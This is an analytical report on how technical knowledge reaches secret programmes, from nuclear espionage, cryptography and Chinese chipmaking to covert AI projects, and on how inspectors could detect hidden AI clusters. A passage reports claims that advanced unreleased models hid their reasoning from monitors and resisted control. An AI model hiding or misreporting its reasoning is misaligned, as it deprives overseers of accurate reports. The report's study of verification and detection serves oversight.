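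The documents mainly saved the Soviet team from exploring dead ends. The Americans had pursued several approaches at once because they did not know which would work, whereas Khariton's team could concentrate on one. The historian David Holloway judged in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that without this intelligence the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, rather than in 1949. A committee of the US Congress estimated in 1951 that espionage saved at least 18 months. Both are judgements about what would have happened without the spying. The committee was writing at the height of the spy scandals and had some reason to exaggerate the spies' contribution, while Khariton had some reason to minimise it.

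The estimates are also uncertain because a bomb needs a design and a supply of plutonium or enriched uranium, and people can work on both at once. The total time is roughly

*t* = max(*t*<sub>design</sub>, *t*<sub>material</sub>)

Suppose the material takes four years to obtain, and the design takes six years without stolen documents and three with them. The documents then save two years rather than three, because the designers have to wait a year for the material. If the material took six years, the documents would save nothing. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that nobody can tell from the historical record how long the design would have taken if the material had been available from the start.

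### Three physicists and a library

One experiment, begun in May 1964 at a US weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, did isolate the design. It tested whether a few capable physicists with no weapons experience could design a nuclear bomb from public sources. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) gives the question and dates. The "Nth country" was the unknown next country that might acquire nuclear weapons. The laboratory chose two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, and a third joined in 1965. They could use open literature and unclassified computer support.

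They finished in April 1967, after about three person-years of work. Their design was too big for a missile but small enough for an aircraft or a truck. One of the designers said that James Frank, the Livermore veteran who edited the experiment's report, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", comparable to Hiroshima. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the declassified material, which omits almost all the technical content.

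Unlike the scientists of 1943, the newcomers knew that a bomb could work, and they could read two decades of published research on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors. They chose a plutonium design because they found it a more interesting challenge, though they admitted that they could have finished much sooner with the simpler type of bomb used at Hiroshima. Two reviewers remarked that a real country's government might have preferred quick results.

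The experiment is strong evidence that by 1967 open literature could supply a workable design to sufficiently able readers. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these three came from the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. Nobody built the bomb, and the three could not have done so without an industry behind them. The team estimated in its report that a plant to make the plutonium would cost about $60 million, plus $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff.

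Livermore let the three communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, to keep unwritten knowledge from reaching them. In person, they could have learned from an expert's raised eyebrow that they were on the wrong track.

### Why good documents were not enough

MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that turning a design into a bomb takes tacit knowledge, which is hard to pass on in documents. The physicists who planned Los Alamos badly underestimated how much of it they would need. The basic idea of the bomb was in place by early 1943, and the physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because he thought the design would be easy once the material was available. The first staffing plan had room for 43 people, including five secretaries, but less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Most of the unexpected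 work was in engineering, such as making explosives far more precisely than any earlier use had required.

Four decades later the weapons laboratories had powerful computers and long technical records, but their designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a new colleague still needed about five years to become useful. One designer had tried to write a secret textbook of weapons design and given up. The designers had an interest in making this claim, because many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests and the need for experienced judgement was part of their case. However, the laboratories' computer specialists, who had more reason to trust written methods, did not contradict them.

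When Livermore opened in 1952, staff with the right clearances could read everything Los Alamos had written down, but few of them had designed a weapon before, and relations between the two laboratories were poor. Livermore's first three tests failed or fell far short, and it had no success until March 1955. Inexperience was only part of the reason, because Livermore had also deliberately tried new designs rather than copy those of Los Alamos.

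The table shows how long the first five countries took to build a bomb, and what help they had.

| Country | Start | First test | Years | Help from earlier programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Stolen description of the American bomb |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | Some wartime experience with bomb materials, but no known design |
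| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Soviet equipment and training, but no complete design |

Every later programme took longer than the original. Britain's is the most surprising case, because more than twenty of its scientists had been at Los Alamos and they compiled a manual from memory. But they had not worked on every part of the bomb, and knowing what a finished component looked like was not enough to make it. An early plan for British atomic research provided for fewer than 400 staff. By 1952 the programme had over 5,000, with more than 1,000 working only on weapons.

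These durations alone can't measure tacit knowledge, because the later countries had less money or less urgency than the wartime United States, and each had to produce its own material. Hydrogen bombs also spread differently. The United States took seven years to get from its first atomic bomb to its first hydrogen bomb, while the Soviet Union took four, Britain five, China three and France eight. Once a country had an experienced weapons laboratory, knowing that the next step was possible seems to have helped a great deal.

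Some of the know-how that took the early programmes time to develop is now built into products that anyone can buy, which MacKenzie and Spinardi call "black boxing". A modern computer does in moments the arithmetic that occupied rooms of people at Los Alamos. Such products did not fully replace experience in Iraq's programme, which began in the mid-1970s. Its staff searched the literature thoroughly, obtained relevant software and bought advanced equipment from Western companies. By 1991 they still had no bomb, partly because a shortage of skilled people hampered both its design and the production of uranium. An Israeli air raid in 1981 had also destroyed their likely source of plutonium.

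### Biological weapons

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed former weapons scientists, argues that the success of a bioweapons programme depended on whether the organisation let its people build up practical skills, share them and correct one another's mistakes. Biology can seem an easier route for a secret programme, because laboratories are cheaper than reactors and researchers publish so much, but she argues that money, materials and literature were not enough.

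In the early 1970s, leading Soviet scientists used published Western work on genetic engineering to persuade their government that it was falling behind. The government set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that looked civilian, as part of a biological weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. It is unclear how much spies contributed to the programme.

Secrecy kept the Soviet programme hidden but also made it less productive. Staff at one institute often could not find out what another had already learned. A plant in Kazakhstan took several years to reproduce a weapon developed elsewhere in the programme, even with written procedures and visiting specialists from the original sites. The expanded programme ran for nearly two decades, and Western governments grasped its scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

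Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had plenty of money and several members with scientific training. It began working on biological weapons around 1990, but none of its attempted attacks with them is known to have killed anyone. In Ouagrham-Gormley's account, the cult gave the work to a small, loyal group without the right practical experience. The cult's leader interfered, and because the group was isolated, no outside expert could point out its errors. The cult had more success with chemical weapons, which it used in March 1995 to kill more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway.

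We can infer little about a well-run state from a chaotic cult. The Soviet case is more useful because it suggests that secrecy slows learning even in a hidden programme with plenty of staff and money. Living organisms are also unusually sensitive to handling, so written instructions for working with them are less reliable than those for a computer program.

### Secret cryptographers ahead of the public

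In cryptography, secret agencies have sometimes known important results years before the public. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes this need. The recipient can publish a key that locks messages and keep private a different key that unlocks them.

James Ellis, who worked for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that public-key encryption was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, using number theory that had been public for centuries. Neither needed stolen documents or industrial facilities. Academics in the United States later made the same discoveries independently, and GCHQ did not reveal its work until 1997.

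Differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers, stayed secret for much longer. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the encrypted versions differ. Some differences occur more often than chance would predict, and these reveal information about the key. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique in 1990. They found that the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher IBM had designed in the 1970s, was surprisingly resistant to it, but that small changes to the design made the cipher much weaker.

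The resistance was deliberate. Don Coppersmith, a member of IBM's team, confirmed in 1994 that the designers had known about the attack by 1974. They had kept it secret after discussions with the US National Security Agency (NSA), which also knew of it, because the technique worked against many other ciphers.

| Discovery | Known in secret | Published | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | 1970 | 1976 | 6 years |
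| Practical public-key encryption | 1973 | 1977 | 4 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 or earlier | 1990 | At least 16 years |

A hidden programme can read what everyone else publishes and add its own discoveries. If *K*<sub>public</sub> is the set of published results and *K*<sub>secret</sub> the set that the programme has found or stolen, then the results available to it are

*K*<sub>hidden</sub> = *K*<sub>public</sub> ∪ *K*<sub>secret</sub>

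This set always contains *K*<sub>public</sub>, so a hidden programme has access to at least as much written knowledge as the public does, and possibly more. Outsiders cannot work out the size of *K*<sub>secret</sub> from journals, just as nobody outside the secret agencies can tell who already knew of the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026.

A secret programme can know more than public researchers without being able to do more. GCHQ made little practical use of its discovery for years, partly because computers were slow, while the academics and companies that came later built products from theirs. The formula also leaves out tacit knowledge, which a programme cannot get by reading. Cryptography is close to the best case for a secret lead, because a small group of mathematicians can make a discovery with very little equipment.

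IBM's work on its cipher is also the most similar of these cases to AI safety research, because it was defensive and the company published the finished cipher. A reader who understood why the design was so resistant could have worked out the attack. As far as the public record shows, nobody outside secret research did so for about fifteen years.

### China's attempt to copy a chipmaking machine

The most recent case bears directly on AI because it concerns the machines that make advanced chips. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses very short-wavelength light to print tiny circuits on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that do this, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. In December 2025, Reuters reported in *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype in early 2025. The prototype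 produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

The article relies heavily on anonymous sources, who described an effort that combined nearly every way of acquiring knowledge. Former ASML engineers worked there under false names. Government policy documents show China had offered experts working abroad signing bonuses starting at about $420,000 to $700,000. The team salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others through intermediaries. About 100 recent graduates were filmed taking components apart and reassembling them. Such recordings can turn tacit knowledge into something others can study. The sources said copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans.

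But the veterans could not bring everything with them. The prototype lagged mainly because its builders struggled to obtain optics like those of the German company Zeiss, whose mirrors take months to make. ASML depends on 5,100 suppliers, and each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026, *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*). Much of the relevant know-how therefore belongs to people who never worked for ASML.

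China has made limited progress since the Reuters report. In October 2026 Richard Yu, a senior executive at Huawei, confirmed that China was developing EUV lithography (WinFuture, *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*, 2026). The same month a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, presented a light source that it said was 90% Chinese-made. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) gives its power as 15 watts, whereas commercial machines use 250 watts or more.

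China is further along with deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the older technology. It began producing an advanced type in July, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). But *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts China's output at five lithography machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leading Chinese DUV machine contains Zeiss lenses of a kind sold only to ASML.

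Forecasts for EUV seem to disagree widely, partly because they concern different achievements.

| Who | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government's goal (Reuters) | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project (Reuters) | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 |
| Langdao Silex (Jo) | A commercial light source | 2029–2031 |
| Low and colleagues | Machines on a commercial scale | Late 2030s |
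| Outside experts (Jo) | A viable machine | Not within a decade |

The experts' doubts come from *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), in which two Korean professors suggest that such announcements may also serve to attract funding or weaken support for export controls. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, whose company has its own interests, said in November that the lack of EUV machines left China 10 to 15 years behind in advanced chips, according to 凤凰网's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026). He also argued that cutting off technology completely could spur Chinese companies to develop their own.

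ASML's history allows a rough check on the forecast of the late 2030s. The company had a working prototype in 2001, and chips made with its machines reached the market 18 years later, in 2019. At the same pace, a country with a prototype in early 2025 would have chips on the market in 2043. China should be faster, because it knows that the method works and can study finished machines. The forecast is about five years earlier than ASML's pace would imply.

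### How far the comparison with AI holds

Software differs from all these machines because people can copy a program or a set of model weights exactly, whereas two bombs or lenses made from the same drawings may differ in ways that matter. Somebody who downloads an open-weight model can use it without relearning how to make it. Published training code also contains many small decisions that a paper would leave out, so people who run it don't have to work them out themselves. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model 130 days after OpenAI announced o1, while the Soviet Union took four years to copy a bomb even with a detailed description. The difference is striking, although the comparison overstates how much easier software is to copy, because DeepSeek had an experienced team and a strong base model.

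AI engineers can also learn from failure more easily than nuclear weapons designers can. A failed small training run uses some computing time, and the team can change one setting and try again the same day. A nuclear test destroys the device and may alert foreign intelligence agencies.

AI systems can supply some expertise themselves. A model can explain a paper, write the code for an experiment and work out why the experiment failed. The agents that Chen, Wen and Kirchner set to work on alignment problems did much of this without human help. Iraq could buy equipment but not the help of people who knew how to use it. A hidden AI programme can download a model that does part of that work. How much expertise a model can replace is unclear. Its training texts also lack knowledge that nobody has written down, so it would have to rediscover that knowledge by experiment.

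Large training runs are less like software. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists some of what a country needs for a nuclear weapon, including money, specialists in materials and electronics, computing power, a site, and institutions that can manage a large construction project. Much of that list would apply to a leading AI developer, with chips in place of uranium. Keeping tens of thousands of chips working together for months also takes practical experience, and there is no sign that Linwei Ding's files from Google gave anyone that ability. The chips are made with machines that China has spent years trying to copy.

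The formula for the bomb's timetable also applies to hidden AI programmes. If a programme has to wait three years for chips and its engineers could reinvent a published method in one year, having the method does not bring its first large model forward. If the chips are already running, the method could save most of that year.

The Nth Country Experiment and the early work at GCHQ are closer parallels than the Soviet bomb to a programme applying alignment methods to a downloaded model, because a few able people could make a lot of progress by reading and thinking. But the programme would already have its base model, while the three Livermore physicists in the Nth Country Experiment still had no plutonium.

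## What a hidden AI programme could build from public research

A hidden AI programme can start with a finished model and a large literature on how to improve it, an advantage no secret weapons programme had. How much further it gets depends on who runs it, because governments, companies and small groups lack different resources.

### Four kinds of hidden programme

A covert state project has money and can get chips and engineers from its country's companies. Scher's example is a secret Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Such a project would have to hide from rival intelligence agencies, which becomes harder as it adds buildings and employees.

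A small group has little money and few chips, so it depends almost entirely on models and methods that others publish. Scher expects rogue academics and similar groups to progress slowly or through a completely new approach to AI, if they progress at all.

A well-known company can still hide how capable its models are. The evidence for this kind of hidden programme is much better than for the others. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) cites more than two dozen unnamed sources who said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years.

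According to the same sources, these models are difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and the most advanced ones have hidden their reasoning or given monitors a false account of it. If so, companies with large alignment teams already have very capable systems that do not reliably follow their developers' intentions. Some employees think the companies should keep future models internal. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Keeping models internal would stop outsiders from distilling them, but it would also make it harder to judge from released models how capable the most advanced systems are.

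Any of these owners could also run a project that breaks an international ban. Unlike the other projects, it would have inspectors looking for it, and its staff and suppliers would be breaking the law. No such ban exists, so every estimate of such projects is a forecast.

Published AI safety research probably helps leading AI companies least, because they already have their own unpublished methods. It could help a covert state project more, since such a project has resources but may lack experience.

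### The path of a covert state project

If a government with a strong technology industry started a secret AI project today, each step would require something different, and some steps would be much easier to detect than others.

| Step | Scarce input | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Download the best open-weight model | Hardware to run it | Almost nothing, because many people download the same files |
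| Add published methods | Engineers who can judge which methods to try | Very little |
| Recruit experienced researchers | People who have trained large models | Whistleblowers, interviews, researchers who stop publishing |
| Obtain more chips | Advanced AI chips | Production and sales records, payments |
| Run small experiments | Good ideas and researchers' time | Very little |
| Train at large scale | Chips and electricity | Heat, power use, construction, a large staff |

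After the download, the project has a model a few months behind the public frontier. The model already reflects a good deal of safety research, because developers such as DeepSeek train their models on human or AI feedback before they publish the weights. New safety papers can only add to that, perhaps by helping the project make the model more dependable or adapt it to grade work that no program can check automatically.

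Experienced researchers are rarer. Scher reports that estimates of how many people could contribute to frontier AI range from thousands, counting only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer. Scher considers tens of thousands reasonable. In a group that small, an intelligence agency could notice if several well-known specialists disappeared from public life, much as Flerov noticed the missing physics papers.

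The number of chips available depends on the country. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to computing power equal to about 2.8 million H100s, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A secret cluster of 100,000 H100s would take less than 4% of the central estimate. But Chinese companies rent some of that computing power through the cloud, and the chips' owners know who their customers are.

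Scher argues that inspectors could not reliably find small experiments because they need so few chips. A hidden programme becomes much easier to detect when it tests its best ideas at scale.

### What training at scale requires

An H100 server uses about one kilowatt per chip in practice, according to Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*. If cooling adds 60%, the central assumption in that study, the power a cluster of *n* chips needs is

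*P* = *n* × 1 kW × 1.6

For 100,000 chips this gives 160 megawatts, about as much as 130,000 American homes use.

A project needs fewer chips if it trains for longer. Parshall calculates that 20,000 H100s could complete a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in two years, using 32 megawatts on average. That is close to the minimum number of chips for a two-year run, because they would have to run without a break at about 80% of their rated speed.

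There is also a limit to how long a run is worth continuing. If it takes too long, somebody who starts later with better chips and methods will finish with a better model. The longest worthwhile run, in years, is

*T* = 1 / (*g*<sub>H</sub> + *g*<sub>S</sub> + *g*<sub>I</sub>)

where the three terms are the growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, compute efficiency and spending, each as a natural logarithm. Parshall assumes that under an international agreement these would grow by 6%, 50% and 3% a year, which gives about two years. If hardware improves by 37% a year and methods threefold, as they do without an agreement, the limit is less than nine months even if spending stays constant. Rapid public progress therefore forces a hidden project that wants to keep up to use more chips at once, which makes it easier to find.

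A government that doesn't need secrecy could build on a far larger scale. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* discusses a national project drawing 7.4 gigawatts, about 46 times as much power as a cluster of 100,000 H100s. It concludes that such a project would run short of chips before energy.

### How inspectors could find a hidden site

Large data centres are hard to disguise because they produce so much heat. Epoch AI looks for them in satellite images, and 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* explains that cooling equipment outside or on top of a building is one of the main clues. The size and number of the cooling units also indicate how much power the site uses.

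*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that searching satellite images for data centres works well down to about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. In the test it relies on, a program found every data centre above that size and missed all four of the smaller ones in the sample. Smaller sites use the same cooling equipment as hospitals and supermarkets, and there are more of them to check. Perhaps 335 to 1,325 known data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, while 10,000 to 30,000 use more than a tenth of a megawatt.

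The limit of 10,000 chips comes from a single public study of sites that nobody had tried to hide. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

Electricity records offer another way to search. A cluster of only 16 H100s uses about as much power as 20 American homes, day and night, and Parshall finds that a site with its own meter would usually stand out. In a similar search in British Columbia, BC Hydro compared readings at different points in its network to find illegal cannabis farms that were stealing power, and reduced the theft by over 80%. A small cluster that shares a meter with a much larger user is harder to identify, so inspectors would have to visit buildings. In many of Parshall's scenarios, the number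 of visits is similar to the roughly 30,000 that US workplace safety inspectors make each year.

Inspectors can also look for hidden programmes by tracing chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located only 15% of the total in specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could identify the owners of most of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That would be a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. There is no evidence that anyone has gathered so many chips in secret.

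In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to hunting for secret data centres, because a few companies make nearly all advanced chips and because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. Tracking is most effective for new chips, and any chips diverted before it began would still have to be found.

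### Data centres under the sea

Some researchers have worried that a state could put a secret data centre on the seabed, where satellites cannot see it. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examined whether a cluster of 100,000 H100s could work there. They estimate it would need about 150 megawatts and think a state could supply the power and cooling.

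Repairs are the greatest difficulty. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have a fault every half hour. Many repairs require somebody to unplug a part or clean a cable, which is not possible inside today's underwater data centres because they stay sealed for years.

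Teague and colleagues conclude that only a wealthy state that accepts high costs and long delays could build such a site, and that hiding one on land would be much easier. Other countries would be most likely to detect such a site while it was being built or maintained. The world has only about 60 cable-laying ships, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables that a large cluster would need.

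### Six layers of verification

An agreement would also have to cover known data centres, because a government could secretly use one for a forbidden training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent ways to check for this.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips keep a record of what they have done | Unsolved technical problems, and some older chips may need replacing |
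| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Inspectors check whether the declared work accounts for all the chips' activity | Requires new sensors and computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations through a protected channel | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
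| Interviews | Inspectors question employees | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Each country gathers its own evidence | Other countries find the evidence hard to check |

The last three could start soon, since they need little new technology. The first three need years of development, and until then a determined state could probably get around them. Inspectors can attach taps and sensors only to chips they have found, so finding hidden sites would depend mainly on informants and intelligence agencies. The proposal covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so it might not catch a small group that adapts a downloaded model.

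### Forecasts for a project that breaks a ban

The most detailed estimates concern a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a "Plan A", in which the two countries keep nearly all AI chips in data centres that both can inspect and delay superintelligence until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox report that the monitoring equipment would cost a few billion dollars at first and then add 0.1 to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

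The forecasters also modelled a Chinese project that starts diverting chips a year before the agreement. A comment on *Additional Research for Plan A* quotes their estimate that the project could obtain 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear evidence of this. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says a project with 1.5% would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

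A commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, who appears to have worked on the plan, says a covert project would have about one thirtieth of the computing power that leading companies had before the agreement. The commenter estimates a 10% chance that the project would build AI as good as the best human experts by 2040 without being detected, and about a 50% chance that the agreement will collapse or seriously weaken by then. The covert project may therefore be the smaller danger.

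These numbers all come from one group's model, and the group says its members disagreed about this part. The model also assumes that nobody discovers a far more efficient kind of AI. One reader pointed out that the central estimate for diverted chips, about 1.5 million H100s, equals the computing power of more than a million human brains, if a brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. A project that learned to use its chips as efficiently as a brain would have plenty of computing power. The reply was that people have long tried to imitate the brain without success, so such a breakthrough is unlikely.

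### When AI systems do the research

Until now, a hidden programme has needed both experts and chips. Scher argues that once AI systems can do most AI research, such a programme will need only chips. Agents like those of Chen, Wen and Kirchner already do part of that research.

A simple model shows how much this might help. If *n* researchers can each plan and analyse *e* experiments a month, and the programme has *C* chip-hours a month for experiments that take *c* chip-hours each, then the number of experiments per month is

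min(*n* × *e*, *C* / *c*)

Suppose the programme has ten experts who can handle five experiments each, and enough chips for 200 experiments. It can run only 50. Agents that do the work of 30 more experts would raise this to 200, but extra agents beyond that would not add more experiments. The agents also need chips, and if they use a quarter of the total, the limit falls to 150.

A shortage of chips does not stop progress completely, because better researchers can choose more informative experiments. Scher notes that published analyses disagree about how much such a shortage slows progress.

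Agents are a weaker substitute for tacit knowledge. In the earlier example of 20 plausible ideas, a recruit who remembered which 15 had failed saved the team 7.5 large experiments on average. An agent working only from public papers would lack that information, and rediscovering the failures would use chips that the programme is short of.

A smaller staff also makes a programme harder to detect. If each employee has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 92% with 500 employees and 10% with 20. The 0.5% rate is invented, but the calculation shows why whistleblower schemes may become less effective as AI systems replace people. Companies could partly compensate by monitoring requests to their AI services, but they could not monitor a model that runs on the programme's own chips.

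A programme that relies on AI agents to do its research must also be able to trust them. If the agents hide their reasoning, as Mills's sources say the most advanced models do, they could mislead their owners about experimental results. Published methods for monitoring and aligning agents would make the programme safer and probably more productive.

### Whether to restrict research

The main argument for restricting research is that better methods weaken limits on chips over time. As a member of the Plan A discussion put it, "Algorithms diffuse to covert projects, but compute doesn't." If methods keep getting three times more efficient each year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today will need 10,000 in about two years. Inspectors may not be able to find a site that small.

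Scher guesses that a ban would reduce frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its former level, because most researchers and investors obey the law. Progress would fall by less than research effort. In the earlier model, progress is proportional to *L*<sup>0.31</sup>, where *L* is research effort, so a tenth of the effort still produces about half the progress.

| Research effort | Yearly gain from better methods | Time until a tenth of the chips is enough | Time to make up for having a thirtieth of the chips |
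|---|---|---|---|
| Present level | 3-fold | 2.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 10% | 1.7-fold | 4.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 1% | 1.3-fold | 8.7 years | 12.9 years |

On these figures, a ban would give inspectors two to seven extra years before a large project could shrink to a size that is hard to detect. The exponent comes from a guess about a 10% change in effort, so applying it to a cut of 90% or more extrapolates far beyond that guess. The table also counts only human effort. If AI systems on hidden chips do the research, a ban will achieve less even if people obey it.

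Scher adds that inspectors could review the code of every training run in known data centres. A covert project might still invent new methods on a few hidden chips, but it could not use them on the largest clusters without revealing them to inspectors.

Enforcing a ban would give governments powers that Scher warns they could misuse for surveillance, political repression or the suppression of legitimate research. Astral Codex Ten argues that stopping progress in chips and algorithms entirely could require authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown. A ban also cannot recall published papers or downloaded models, and covert state projects are the least likely to obey it.

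Tom Davidson, a critic of Plan A, argues that countries that restrict methods but keep building data centres will accumulate a huge stock of chips. If the agreement collapsed, they could quickly turn those chips to dangerous research. Limiting the number of chips would avoid this and be easier to enforce, but it would give up more of the economic benefits of AI.

### Which safety research a ban might catch

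Scher leaves open exactly which research an agreement would forbid. The draft agreement Scher starts from covers work likely to advance frontier capabilities. It separates banned research from controlled research, which may continue under supervision, and several of the safety methods in this report would be close to the line between the two.

Limits on training compute alone would miss most of them. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in several proposed agreements, and the lowest would require monitoring of training above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. OpenAI's human feedback training for InstructGPT used about half that. To prevent another advance of this kind, a government would have to restrict the research itself.

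An agreement restricting AI research would be most likely to affect alignment methods that make models more useful, such as learning from human or AI feedback and rewarding individual reasoning steps. It could also restrict automated alignment research, even if the results were harmless. To keep AI systems from doing AI research, Scher suggests that an agreement might limit programming code to 5% of a model's training data and forbid high scores on tests of research ability. A model that met those conditions would probably be a poor alignment researcher.

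Interpretability is harder to classify because most of its findings have had little effect on capability, but a future finding might have more. Tests for dangerous capabilities would have to continue in some form, since inspectors would need them to check whether a model had become more capable than the agreement allowed. Those tests would include trying to get the best possible performance from a model, and a hidden programme could use the same techniques on its own models.
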